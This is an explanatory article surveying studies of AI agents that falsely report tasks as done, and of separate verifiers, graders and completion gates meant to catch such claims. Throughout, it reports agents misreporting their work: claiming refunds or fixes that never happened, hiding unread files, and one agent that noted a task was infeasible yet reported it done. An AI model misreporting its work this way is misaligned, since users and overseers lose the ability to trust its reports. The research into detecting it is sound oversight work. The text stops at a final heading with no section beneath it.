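# How separate verifier processes detect false task-completion claims by AI agents

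## False completion claims and separate verifiers

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating software, such as changing bookings, editing files or using desktop applications. When it stops, it usually reports how the task went, and sometimes the report is wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a study that draws mostly on simulated customer-service conversations, describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card. The airline's database has no record of the refund. A crash or a refusal would have given someone a reason to check, but the customer leaves satisfied and never receives the money.

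One remedy is to have a separate program, a second model or a staff member check the database before anyone relies on the agent's report. Researchers have built many such checks, but they differ so much in the information they can access and in what happens after they find a fault that a good result for one design is weak evidence about another.

### Claims, states and graders

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that assembles the model's context, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. They define task completion by the state at the end of the run. If the task was to clone a code repository and start a server, it is complete when the repository has been cloned and the server is running, regardless of the agent's final message.

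Environment state is the actual condition of the database, files, device or service that the agent works on. A completion claim is the agent's statement or signal that the task is done. It can be a sentence to a customer or a value in a status field. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 25 simulated robot-arm tasks, the agent ends a run with a call that includes a true-or-false claim of success.

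A false completion claim is a claim that a task is done when the environment state shows that it is not. Some papers call this "false success" or "overclaim". An honest failure is a failed run in which the agent says that it did not finish. A run can also fail without the agent making either statement. Claude Opus 5, run in Lyu and colleagues' harness, failed 38 of 75 attempts. Of those, 13 ended in a false claim, 14 were honest failures, and 11 ended with no claim because the attempt hit a limit on tool calls or time.

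A completion claim can meet the definition even if the agent did work on the task and did not intend to deceive. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) includes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". Most of the work was real, but the agent had created a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request that the user cared about tracked a branch in a contributor's fork.

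Agents can also finish a task without reporting that they have. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) test agents that move through simulated houses, and score whether an agent reaches the required state separately from whether it correctly reports completion. Two of their models each reached the required state in about 40% of episodes. Doubao-Seed-1.8 correctly reported completion in nearly all of those episodes (37.1% of the total), but InternVL3.5-38B did so in fewer than half (17.4% of the total), largely because it kept going after reaching the goal until it ran out of steps. A benchmark that counted only the combined result would show a gap of almost 20 percentage points, and would hide the fact that both models reached the required state about equally often.

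In benchmark studies, researchers identify false completion claims with a grader, a check that is hidden from the agent and treated as the truth once the run is over. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of harnesses, points out that because no harness shows the agent the acceptance criterion during the run, the agent has to construct one, and its final check rests on evidence that it produced itself.

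A separate verifier is a program, model or person outside the agent's session that judges whether the task is done. Its verdict helps someone decide whether to accept the work, whereas a grader scores a run for researchers. The same code can do both jobs, but then agreement between the verifier and the grader is not evidence that the verifier is accurate.

### What the verifier can see

*Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for writing verifiers automatically, lists the evidence a verifier may receive: the record of the run, the environment as it stood at the start, and the environment as the agent left it. A transcript judge reads the record, which contains what the agent wrote and what the tools returned, but cannot query the environment. If the agent never looked up the refund, the judge has no refund entry to read. In a live-state check, the verifier queries the environment itself,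 outside the agent's session.

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) checked the same runs using several levels of access. Agents had to copy a file to a named storage site within 30 seconds, and in 23 of 56 runs without an injected fault the copy did not arrive in time. A user relying on the agents' own reports would have accepted 21 of those 23. A transcript judge accepted none of them, but it also failed to accept 20 of the 33 copies that had arrived, in four cases because its output was unreadable. A single check of the storage state when the agent reported accepted one of the 23 misses. Checks every three seconds up to the deadline accepted none, but this result was guaranteed because the study used those checks to define a miss.

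On a second task, deleting a file from every site, the single reading did much worse and accepted nine of 16 failures. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair faulty systems, also shows how one reading can mislead. In a modified task, an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could hold. Eleven of 17 runs ended with the agent reporting that the fault was resolved. In all eleven, the agent had tried a test write on the live system, and it succeeded just before the fault returned, so the result was accurate but almost immediately out of date.

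A verifier can also be allowed to run commands or operate the system. *AJ-Bench* (2026) reports that judges with tools and access to the environment are substantially more accurate than judges that only read the record, though still unreliable on complex tasks with many steps. However, a verifier with free access may alter what it is inspecting. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) therefore recommends that the verifier work in the agent's own environment, with the same files and tools but read-only access. *VeriCUA* (2026) accepts more risk. Its judge sends a second model, the probe, to operate the live environment and collect missing evidence. The probe's instructions limit it to inspection, but instructions are a weaker barrier than file permissions, and each round of probing starts from whatever state the previous round left behind.

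### How far the verifier stands from the agent

The baseline is self-verification, the checks that an agent runs on its own work within its own session. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten command-line agents. Agents that produced a complete solution went on to check it in 99.5% of runs, but those checks exposed only 61% of the wrong solutions. A plausible reason is that an agent that has misread the task tests its solution against the same misreading, though these percentages can't establish that.

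The smallest separation between a verifier and the agent it checks is a fresh context. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for desktop tasks in which a verifier starts when the main agent tries to finish. The verifier receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. Every run in the study uses Claude Opus 4.8, so the verifier and the agent have different information but use the same model.

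Using a different model as the verifier does not guarantee more independence from the agent. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, review the work of seven coding models. This reviewer also starts in a fresh context, but in some versions it receives the agent's full record or uses the agent's claims as a guide to what needs checking. In those versions, it is more exposed to the agent's account than a second copy of the agent's own model that has read nothing.

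A fixed program is a more independent verifier. Orzechowski and colleagues use one, and an operator sets its pass condition before the agent starts work. A confident closing message from the agent can't affect its result, but the program checks only what the condition specifies. Their copying task compares byte counts, so a file of the right length with the wrong contents would pass. A person can also be a separate verifier, like the airline customer who checks a card statement at home, though only after the fact.

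Access and separation often change together, so a comparison can't show which one mattered. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic evaluators with human verdicts on 120 runs. A fixed program agreed with the humans on 113 runs and a model judge on 95. But the program read the application's exact state, while the judge worked from the action record and screenshots. Some of the 18-run gap may come from better evidence and some from replacing a model with a program.

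### What the verdict does

The mildest consequence is a flag for human review. Advani proposes a small text classifier that flags suspicious runs, but only after the run has ended and the customer has received the message.

In a stronger design, used by Orzechowski and colleagues, a gate withholds the agent's report until the storage state meets the condition. This keeps a false claim from reaching the user but does not produce the missing file, so the system also has a recovery step that waits or restarts the agent.

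Other verifiers return their findings to the agent so that it can fix the work. In *StateAct*, the verifier reports what is missing and the agent resumes work, for up to three rounds. In one calendar task, the verifier found only eight of 14 events in the calendar's own store, although a copy in the downloads folder was complete. The critics that Zhang and colleagues tested also return findings. They can run checks in the agent's workspace but don't have permission to edit the result.

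A completion gate is any step that intervenes when the agent tries to finish, by asking for more checking or by withholding acceptance. It need not involve a separate verifier. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the designs called completion gates reopen the work and leave the agent to check itself, and only the designs under "independent review" add a critic.

A verifier can accept incorrect work (false acceptance) or reject correct work (false rejection). The harm from each error depends on what the verdict triggers.

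### Three rates

There are three common ways to express how frequent false claims are, and they give very different numbers for the same runs. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and fails 200 of them, and 90 of the failures end in a false completion claim. Suppose also that every successful run ends with a claim. Then:

- as a share of failed runs, false claims come to 90 out of 200, or 45%;
- as a share of completion claims, they come to 90 out of 890 (the 800 true claims plus the 90 false ones), or about 10%;
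- as a share of all runs, they come to 90 out of 1,000, or 9%.

The share of failed runs that end in a false completion claim shows how often the agent claims success after failing. Someone deciding whether to believe a "done" message needs the share of completion claims that are false. The share of all runs that end in a false claim shows how often a deployment will produce one.

The choice can reverse a ranking. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on the same 361 desktop tasks. One was their own pipeline, built on the model qwen3.7-plus, and the other was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker open model.

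| Agent | False claims | Share of failed runs | Share of completion claims | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90 | 45% of 200 | 10% of 890 | 9% of 1,000 |
| qwen3.7-plus pipeline | 64 | 90% of 71 | 19% of 331 | 18% of 361 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 118 | 48% of 248 | 55% of 214 | 33% of 361 |

The stronger agent, the pipeline, falsely claims completion in almost twice as large a share of its failed runs as the weaker agent does. The weaker agent is clearly worse on the other two rates, and more than half of its completion claims are false. Both results are correct because the pipeline seldom fails but nearly always claims success when it does, whereas 130 of the weaker agent's failures ended without a completion claim. The worked example's assumption that every successful run claims completion does not quite hold in practice, since 23 of the pipeline's successful runs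 never did.

### Catching and preventing

Whether a separate verifier catches agents' false completion claims is a different question from whether its presence makes agents produce fewer of them.

Researchers can measure how well a verifier catches false claims by having it judge claims from stored runs and counting how many of the false ones it rejects. To measure whether it prevents false claims, they have to compare runs with the verifier to runs without it. Prevention is possible only if the verifier can affect the agent before the claim, for example through a warning that a check is coming, a list of findings, or a change in the environment. In the main experiment of Orzechowski and colleagues, the verifier can't affect the agent's first attempt because its readings stay out of the agent's context. The gate can therefore stop a false first report from reaching the user but can't make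 the agent less likely to write one.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, a longer prompt prevented many false claims. The researchers ran the copying task 56 times with the original prompt and 56 times, on the same day, with a prompt that also gave the exact target, the pass condition, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until success or timeout. False reports fell from 23 to 6, mostly because the agents did the task better, with failures dropping from 23 to 8. All 23 failed runs with the original prompt included a false report, compared with six of the eight with the longer prompt, but eight failures are too few to say much about whether the agents had become more candid.

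In the worked example, suppose a reviewer's findings lead the agent to repair half of its 200 failures, and false claims also halve, from 90 to 45. Users are better off, because false claims fall from 9% to 4.5% of all runs and from about 10% to about 5% of completion claims. But the agent still makes false claims in 45% of the runs that fail, so when it fails, it is as likely as before to claim that it succeeded.

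Evidence that verifiers prevent false claims is therefore harder to obtain than evidence that they catch them. It is also more open to confounds, which are differences between the compared conditions, other than the verifier, that could produce the same result. Advani reports far fewer false claims among failed runs in a setting where a simulated customer could also check and change the state (dual control), but treats this pattern as an observation, not as proof of cause.

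## How often agents claim completion falsely without a separate check

To judge whether a separate verifier helps, researchers need to know how often agents falsely claim completion when nothing outside their own session checks the work. In the studies below that followed failed runs to their end, the share of those runs that ended in a false claim ranges from 15% to 90%. The studies differ partly because the software let agents end a run in different ways and because the researchers counted different failures.

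### Failed runs scored by a hidden grader

The table shows how failed runs ended for five agents that had no separate verifier.

| Agent and tasks | Failed runs | False completion claim | Honest failure | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.7-plus pipeline, desktop | 71 | 64 (90.1%) | 0 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 in openJiuwen, command line | 45 | 35 (77.8%) | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness, simulated robot | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 | 11 |
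| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, simulated robot | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI, simulated robot | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 | 3 |

The desktop agent is the pipeline that Kumar and colleagues ran on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. Its mean score was 82.9, against 72.4 for the human reference. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. In 61 of its 64 false claims, it mentioned no obstacle. Its reasoning during the runs was often much less confident than these claims. Phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles" appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs and 131 of the 290 successful ones, though failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which gave such phrases more chance to appear. In one run the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, and then reported it as done.

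These traces are enough for a partial warning system. Kumar and colleagues built an alarm that detects signs such as repetition, heavy token use and talk of changing course, but does not check whether the task is done. At a setting where it went off in 6.6% of successful runs, it caught 42% of the failures, with a median of 31 steps left in the run. It caught none of the failures on media-player and document tasks. The failures it missed typically ended quickly, with a confident claim and little earlier sign of trouble.

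The 90% figure needs some care, mainly because the pipeline screened each task before acting and refused 20 of the 27 that were impossible. Correct refusals seem to count as successes, since 23 successful runs made no completion claim. If so, the failures exclude most of the cases in which an agent would naturally admit defeat. Near misses are probably a smaller problem. OSWorld gives partial credit and the researchers counted any score below 0.99 as a failure, but the published averages imply that failed runs scored only about 0.13 on average.

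In the robot study, Lyu and colleagues told agents to end an attempt with the same call whether they had completed the task or could not proceed, so admitting failure took no more effort than claiming success. This may partly explain why honest failures are so much more common on the robot tasks, but the tasks and models differ too.

Claude Opus 5 appears to make false completion claims slightly less often in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than in the benchmark's own harness. The difference disappears when attempts that hit a call or time limit before the agent could report are excluded. Opus gave a verdict in 27 failed attempts in the benchmark's harness and 23 in Claude Code, and 48% of those verdicts were false in each. GPT-6 Astra's rate was lower, with 3 false verdicts out of 17 (18%), but this could owe much to chance because Astra had only 20 failed attempts. Those 3 false verdicts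 are 15% of all its failures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 36%. Astra also ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a different harness from either of those used for Opus.

Cut-offs can also make an agent look better than it is. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, almost always because it hit a limit, so it had few chances to make a false one.

The command-line figures come from *Finding the Right Fit*, which examined every failed run of one model in one harness on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Of the 45 failed runs, 10 ended without a final report, and the other 35 ended with a report stating that the agent had verified every specified requirement. Even if all 18 successful runs ended with the same statement, it was wrong in about two-thirds of the reports that contained it. Since 71% of all runs failed, a user would have learned almost nothing from the statement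 about whether a run had succeeded. The harness may explain some of the uniformity, because in 54 of the 63 runs it prompted the model to re-check every requirement before finishing.

Chen and colleagues measured how often agents in simulated houses made false reports, as a share of all episodes. The last column below converts some of these figures to a share of the episodes not scored as successes.

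| Model | False reports, share of all 1,000 episodes | Share of unsuccessful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.9% | 89% |

The category of false reports here is slightly broader than false completion claims. One episode in eight asks only about an object's state, such as whether it is on or off, and a wrong answer counts as a false report. The agents also worked under hard conditions, with camera images and no confirmation that any action had succeeded.

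Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of the false success reports came when the agent had neither moved closer to the target nor changed the state of anything relevant. The prompt included an explicit warning against reporting success because a scene looked plausible. The agents may have misjudged the scene, or they may have treated a success report as the normal way to end an episode. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

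### Coding reports checked against the record

Everyday coding work rarely has a hidden grader, so researchers compare the agent's report with the record of what it did. The results depend heavily on how they chose the reports.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found that 235 of the 339 inaccurate claims it classified (69.3%) overstated success. The researchers started from 1,221 passages in real conversations between developers and coding agents, all of which an earlier study had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded, and classified those they could. Every claim was already known to be inaccurate, so the percentage shows what kind of inaccurate claim gets caught and doesn't measure how often agents claim completion falsely.

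It may also exaggerate how dominant overstated success is, because a user who restarts a server and sees the same error will object, but one who gets a wrong explanation of why a fix worked may never find out.

To estimate prevalence, the same researchers drew 500 sessions at random and annotated 435 work reports from them. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. This is the closest of these figures to an everyday rate, but it includes both serious and minor errors. In the study's separate collection of admitted errors, one agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result belonged to an older version and the new one had not started. Another agent's miscount of the to-do files it had created would also count toward the 37% if it appeared in the random sample. The share of reports with a false completion claim can't be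 higher than 37% and is probably lower. Multiplying 37% by 69% would not give a sound estimate, because the two figures come from samples chosen in different ways.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate. The researchers had coding agents build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs, then tested the resulting agents on cases the builders had not seen. Fifty builds from scratch averaged 11.2 points out of 100, and 20 of them scored zero. Yet an audit of the builders' final reports found unsupported claims of completion in only 6 of 42 for these builds (14%) and 3 of 19 for tasks to improve an existing agent's score (16%).

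The audit counted a report only if the builder's own records contradicted it, so the low figures don't show that the builders were candid about poor work. On the builds from scratch, those records covered just two example cases. Eleven of these builds ended with at least 90 points on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A builder that claimed success based on its example score was wrong about the requirement, but nothing it had seen contradicted the claim. The count would probably have been much higher if the audit had used a hidden grader as the standard.

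Wang and colleagues also examined the agents delivered in a third set of tasks, in which the builder added features to an existing product. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an agent, the agent reported outcomes that conflicted with its own logs or state.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured something narrower. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and used the tool records to see which files each agent had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one required file entirely unread, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as reading it. Of those 774 incomplete reviews:

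- 409 (52.8%) came with an explicit claim of a complete review;
- 213 (27.5%) did not disclose the gap;
- 152 (19.6%) admitted it.

The share of incomplete reviews that explicitly claimed to be complete ranged from 10% for Grok-4.6 to 74% for Qwen3.8-27B. Two-thirds of Grok's incomplete reviews did not mention that they were incomplete, so its low figure is not mainly due to candour. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file.

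The 67.9% figure is best read as a stress-test result. Smyth and colleagues built their five scenarios with large, nested collections of files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to agentic work in general.

Their study also complicates the case for live-state checks. Reading a file usually leaves no trace in the environment, so a verifier that queried only the final state could not tell a full review from a partial one. The record of the run is better evidence of which files the agent read.

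### Why the agent's own checks leave so many errors

Most of these agents could check their own work, and many did. Luo and colleagues tested how well such checks work, using ten models on 89 command-line tasks with three runs per task. Language-model judges located the moment in each run when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the run up to that moment in a fresh environment, applied the official grader, and compared the agent's first round of checks with the grader's result for the same solution.

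When an agent's own check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. Passing the check was much weaker evidence that a solution was right. Of every 100 first solutions, about 32 were right and 68 were wrong. The agents' checks passed about 29 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones, so a solution that passed was right only about half the time (51.5%).

On average, agents fixed only 49.4% of the wrong solutions that their checks correctly exposed, from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2. Combining the average detection and repair rates gives a wrong first solution roughly a 30% chance of being caught in the first round and fixed by the end.

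Self-verification is still useful, since accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run. But more capable models did not always catch a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 detected 50% of its wrong first solutions and Qwen3.5-9B detected 70%, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder to spot. About a third of the solutions that GPT-5.5 accepted as correct were wrong.

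These rates can't be converted into rates of false completion claims. The study scores only the first round of checks, and an agent may catch an error later. It also doesn't count agents' final statements, and an agent that finds an error it can't fix might admit it. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 runs with human-corrected labels, each of the three judge models was right 77% to 87% of the time, although the study used their combined votes.

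One of the Kimi K3 failures in *Finding the Right Fit* shows that a careful agent can still convince itself that a false claim is true. The task was to design a small games console whose video output matched a reference pixel for pixel. The agent could not see the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the two outputs. Its repairs cut the mismatch by more than a factor of 100. Then, instead of fixing what remained, the agent compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the design's output, got a mismatch of zero and took this as proof that the design was correct. When the harness prompted it to re-check, it spent seven more turns on the same comparison and again reported pixel-exact output, although 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong.

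More effort on the same test would not have helped. In three of the 35 runs with a false report, the agent saw a discrepancy but dismissed it, for example as a defect in its own test code. The grader then failed the dismissed item in all three runs.

### Using the counts as a baseline

The figures for Claude Opus 5 suggest that a model's rate of false claims varies with the task and setup. Opus falsely claimed success in 34% or 27% of its failed robot attempts, depending on the harness, and falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete file reviews. The form of report also differed. The robot agents filled in a true-or-false field, while Smyth and colleagues asked the agent how it had scoped its review. A team that tests a verifier therefore needs its own baseline from the same model, harness, tasks and form of report. With a baseline from a different setup, a verifier that changed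 nothing could appear to cut false claims by half.

Even a well-matched baseline shows only how many false claims there are to catch, not what the agent will do once it has better information. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, extra copies of the agent that take on part of the work. Requiring subagents led agents to open every file more often. But among the reviews where agents still didn't open every file, between 83% and 100%, depending on the model, hid or denied the omission.

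Chen and colleagues reran their household tasks with two added signals, one for when an object was out of reach and one for when the agent's path was blocked. Neither signal indicated whether the task was done. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points from 69.9%, but its success rate rose by only 0.9 points, and it more often ran out of steps without reporting. Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose by 12.1 points, and its false reports also rose, by 4.0 points from 18.4%. The models' original rates of false reports did not indicate how much the signals would improve each model's success rate.

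## The customer-service comparison and its confounds

Chen and colleagues changed what the agent could see, while Advani's data include a setting where someone else could see the result too. Just under half of the failed runs in two customer-service domains ended in a false completion claim. In another domain, where the simulated customer could inspect and operate the device under repair, the figure was 3%. This gap is the main reason to suspect that a second party prevents false claims as well as catching them, but the domains differ in many other ways.

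### Three domains, one large gap

The runs come from tau2-bench, a test in which an agent serves a customer played by a second language model (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *τ²-Bench*). The agent has a written company policy and a set of tools, while the customer has a goal and some personal details. In the airline and retail domains, only the agent has tools, for jobs such as cancelling a flight or exchanging a purchase. In telecom, the agent can look up and change the customer's account, but the customer controls the phone, with 15 tools that read its condition and 15 that change it. *τ²-Bench* calls this arrangement dual control.

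Advani collected 9,876 graded runs by eight model families from the benchmark's public leaderboard, of which 1,730 were failures. Advani then searched the agent's closing message in each failure for two sets of phrases. The first set signals completion and includes "successfully", "has been", "you're all set", and a refund followed by a dollar amount. The second signals an admission or a hand-off and includes "I cannot", "shall I proceed", and a mention of transfer to a human. A failure with only completion phrases counted as a false claim, and one with only admission or hand-off phrases counted as honest. Failures with both or neither counted as ambiguous.

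| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act on the environment | Agent | Agent | Agent and customer |
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failed runs | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False claims | about 177 | about 424 | 15 |
| False claims, share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Honest failures, share of failures | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Ambiguous, share of failures | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| False claims, share of all runs | 9.8% | 10.5% | 0.4% |

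The airline and retail counts are calculated from Advani's rounded percentages and the overall total of 616 false claims. The paper also gives 48% for retail, and its introduction gives a range of 44–52% for the two domains, but 47% for retail fits the total better.

The rate of false completion claims in the airline domain is about 13 times the telecom rate as a share of failed runs, and about 27 times as a share of all runs. Dividing by failures narrows the gap because telecom agents failed only half as often (11% of runs, against 22% in each of the other domains). The share of completion claims that were false is unknown, because Advani did not label the closing messages of successful runs.

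Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the 442 telecom failures were independent, a 95% interval for the false-claim rate would be about 2% to 6%. Repeated runs of the same tasks aren't fully independent, but accounting for that would not widen the interval to anywhere near 45%.

The mix of models can't explain the gap by itself either. Across all three domains, the share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If the domain made no difference, the telecom rate would be a weighted average of the models' rates, so it would be at least 13%, about four times the actual figure.

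The Qwen result is also evidence against the idea that more reasoning makes reports more accurate. In the runs with false claims, Qwen's reasoning traces averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for the other models. Advani found that the traces tended to contain arguments that the requested action should have worked, without any check of whether it had.

### A replication without a second party

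Phrase-matching is a crude way to identify a claim, so Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, a benchmark of personal tasks such as payments, shopping and music. The agent ends its work by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, and a program separately tests whether the apps are in the right state. The agent wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry in that field.

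This figure depends on which agents Advani included. The published data covered 8,190 runs by four older models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, in four agent designs. Two designs never wrote "fail" in their status field, so Advani excluded them, reasoning that the field carried no information about the outcome. Including them would have raised the rate, because whenever they failed a task and filled in the field, they made a false claim.

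Advani also left out runs that ended with no status, which pushed the figure up. The two remaining designs had 1,042 such runs. If all of them failed and are counted as failures, as unfinished tau2-bench runs are, the rate falls to 49%, close to the retail figure. Users of these two designs would still have had little reason to trust a "success" entry, because 71% of the 2,014 such entries were false.

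AppWorld therefore confirms that false claims are common even when the labels don't depend on wording. It can't confirm the telecom gap, because only the agent acts on the apps in every task.

### What the customer does in a phone repair

Barres and colleagues print a full dialogue that shows how dual control works. Before the conversation starts, the benchmark switches the simulated phone to airplane mode and unseats its SIM card. The customer, John Smith, knows only that the phone has had no service for a few hours.

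The agent finds the account and asks the customer to check the phone's connection. The customer calls a tool whose output lists both faults, but tells the agent only that airplane mode is on and that there is no signal. The agent asks the customer to turn airplane mode off. The customer does so and reports that there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and asks the customer to take it out and put it back. The status bar now shows a full 5G signal. The customer says the problem seems to be solved, and the agent replies that it is glad the fix worked. The grader checks only whether the phone's service status is "connected".

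The agent has no tool that reads the phone, so it relied on the customer to describe the phone's condition. When the first repair failed, the customer could see that and tell the agent immediately. An airline customer has no device to check. If the agent says it has changed a booking, the customer can only believe it or ask again.

The telecom customer is an unusually well-informed verifier. The instructions for this task tell the customer to consider the issue resolved when the status bar shows a signal, which is nearly the grader's condition. In a data-speed task, the customer waits for a speed test to return "excellent". A company that adds a verifier to its own agent will rarely have such a precise acceptance test for each request.

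On the other hand, the customer is not very independent of the agent. The general instructions allow the simulated customer to call a tool only when the agent has asked for it. An agent could in principle avoid a check by never asking for one, although in this dialogue both repair tools returned the status bar without a separate request. The quality of the checking also depends on the customer model. *InfoPO* (2026), a study of agent training, includes customer instructions rewritten after an analysis of failures, which suggests that simulated customers do not always check properly. The rewritten instructions require the customer to run the relevant tool before answering any question about the phone, and not to stop at "good" speed when the goal was "excellent".

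Advani's method also doesn't show whether the customer prevented false claims or caught them, because the labels cover only the closing message. Suppose a telecom agent announces halfway through that the data connection works, the customer runs a speed test and disagrees, and the agent later gives up and transfers the call. That run counts as an honest failure. The 3% figure shows that few failed telecom conversations ended with a false claim, but the agents may have made many more earlier.

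### Repairs and transactions

Almost anyone can tell whether a phone repair has worked, but requests in the airline domain are often harder to satisfy and to judge. In one task that Barres and colleagues print, a customer wants to book the same flight as on an earlier trip, with a second passenger, in an aisle and a middle seat, without insurance, and paid for with a single travel certificate, but wants to drop the second passenger if the price exceeds $500. An agent that overlooks one of these conditions can make a real booking, sincerely report it, and still fail, and there is less room for that kind of mistake when the task is to restore a phone's signal.

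AppWorld, which involves no second party, gives some idea of how much the type of task matters. False claims made up 94.5% of failures on Spotify music tasks but 65.2% on Amazon shopping tasks. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when a task requires a concrete action such as placing an order. That share also fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. These differences of 18 to 29 percentage points are smaller than the telecom gap, but they arose within a single benchmark with the same agents and form of report, and its apps differ less from each other than phone repair does from airline booking.

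The agent's job also differs between retail and telecom. In telecom, the agent is often reporting on work that the customer has just done and described, so it can easily be right by repeating what the customer said. In retail, the customer has no tools and so can't complete the task for the agent, which is why *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), another study of agent training, uses only that domain.

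Model scores suggest that telecom also requires different abilities. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran several models on 50 tasks from each domain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 79% of its airline runs and 77% of its retail runs, but only 34% in telecom. Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, passed 95% in telecom, more than any of the proprietary models. Because the domains differ so much in which models fail and how often, the remaining telecom failures may not be comparable with those in the other domains.

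### Labels built for refunds and bookings

Advani's completion phrases suit transactions, with statements that a reservation, order or refund is confirmed, processed or approved. Some would also match a repair, such as "your service has been restored". But nothing on the list matches "your data is now working" or the agent's closing message in the John Smith dialogue, which says that reseating the card resolved the issue and that the phone has full signal. If that run had failed, Advani's method would have called it ambiguous, even though the agent plainly claimed that the problem was solved.

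Advani compared the labels with human judgement on 200 failed runs, half with each main label, and the human reader agreed with the label 91.5% of the time. However, the sample left out ambiguous runs, which would include any missed repair claims. The sample was also meant to reflect the size of each domain. If that applied to each label separately, only two or three of the 100 false claims in the sample came from telecom.

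About 80 telecom failures were ambiguous. If all of them were false claims, the telecom rate would rise from 3% to about 21% of failures, or from 0.4% to about 2.3% of all runs. The telecom rate would still be less than half the airline rate, even if none of the ambiguous airline failures were false claims.

The limit holds only if the honest-failure labels are correct. About 30% of those labels would also have to be wrong for telecom to reach the airline rate. A human reader rejected 9 of 100 honest-failure labels, only two of them because a successful action had overridden the agent's "I cannot". Labelling errors could therefore reduce the gap from 13-fold to twofold, but they probably can't eliminate it.

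### Hand-offs to a human

Nearly four-fifths of telecom failures are labelled honest, and many of these may be hand-offs. *XYEval* (2026), which examines how agents respond to bad advice, gives an example from telecom. A customer can't send picture messages. The agent has the customer run the remaining checks, but none of them helps. The customer demands a transfer, and the agent ends with a fixed sentence announcing one. That sentence contains one of Advani's hand-off phrases, so the run would count as an honest failure if it failed.

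The label seems fair, since the agent hasn't claimed to have solved anything. But handing over the customer is a scripted exit, and an agent can take it without being especially candid. In Yang and Shi's results, GPT-5 nano, a weak model working as a single agent, handed over the customer in 79 of 150 telecom runs and failed 101. Even if all 49 successful runs were hand-offs, at least 30 of the failures were too.

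Dual control may partly explain these exits, because the customer can see that the phone is still broken and won't accept that the problem is solved. The nature of troubleshooting may also contribute, since exiting is the obvious next step for a support agent that has run out of things to try. The published counts don't separate the two explanations.

Refusals create a related imbalance. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, according to Yang and Shi, the reference solution makes no change to the database, often because the policy forbids what the customer wants. An agent that says "I cannot do that" there may well be right, and the run then counts as a success. In telecom, an agent that says it can't fix the phone has usually failed. Such statements are therefore excluded from the airline failures but included in the telecom failures, which raises the false-claim share in airline and lowers it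 in telecom.

The retail results help show how much this matters, because only 3 of Yang and Shi's 50 retail tasks have a reference solution that changes nothing, so correct refusals must be much rarer there than in airline. Yet false claims make up 47% of retail failures, slightly more than in airline. The imbalance also can't explain the gap in false claims as a share of all runs, because reclassifying honest refusals as successes or failures doesn't change the number of false claims.

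### How the grader decides that a claim is false

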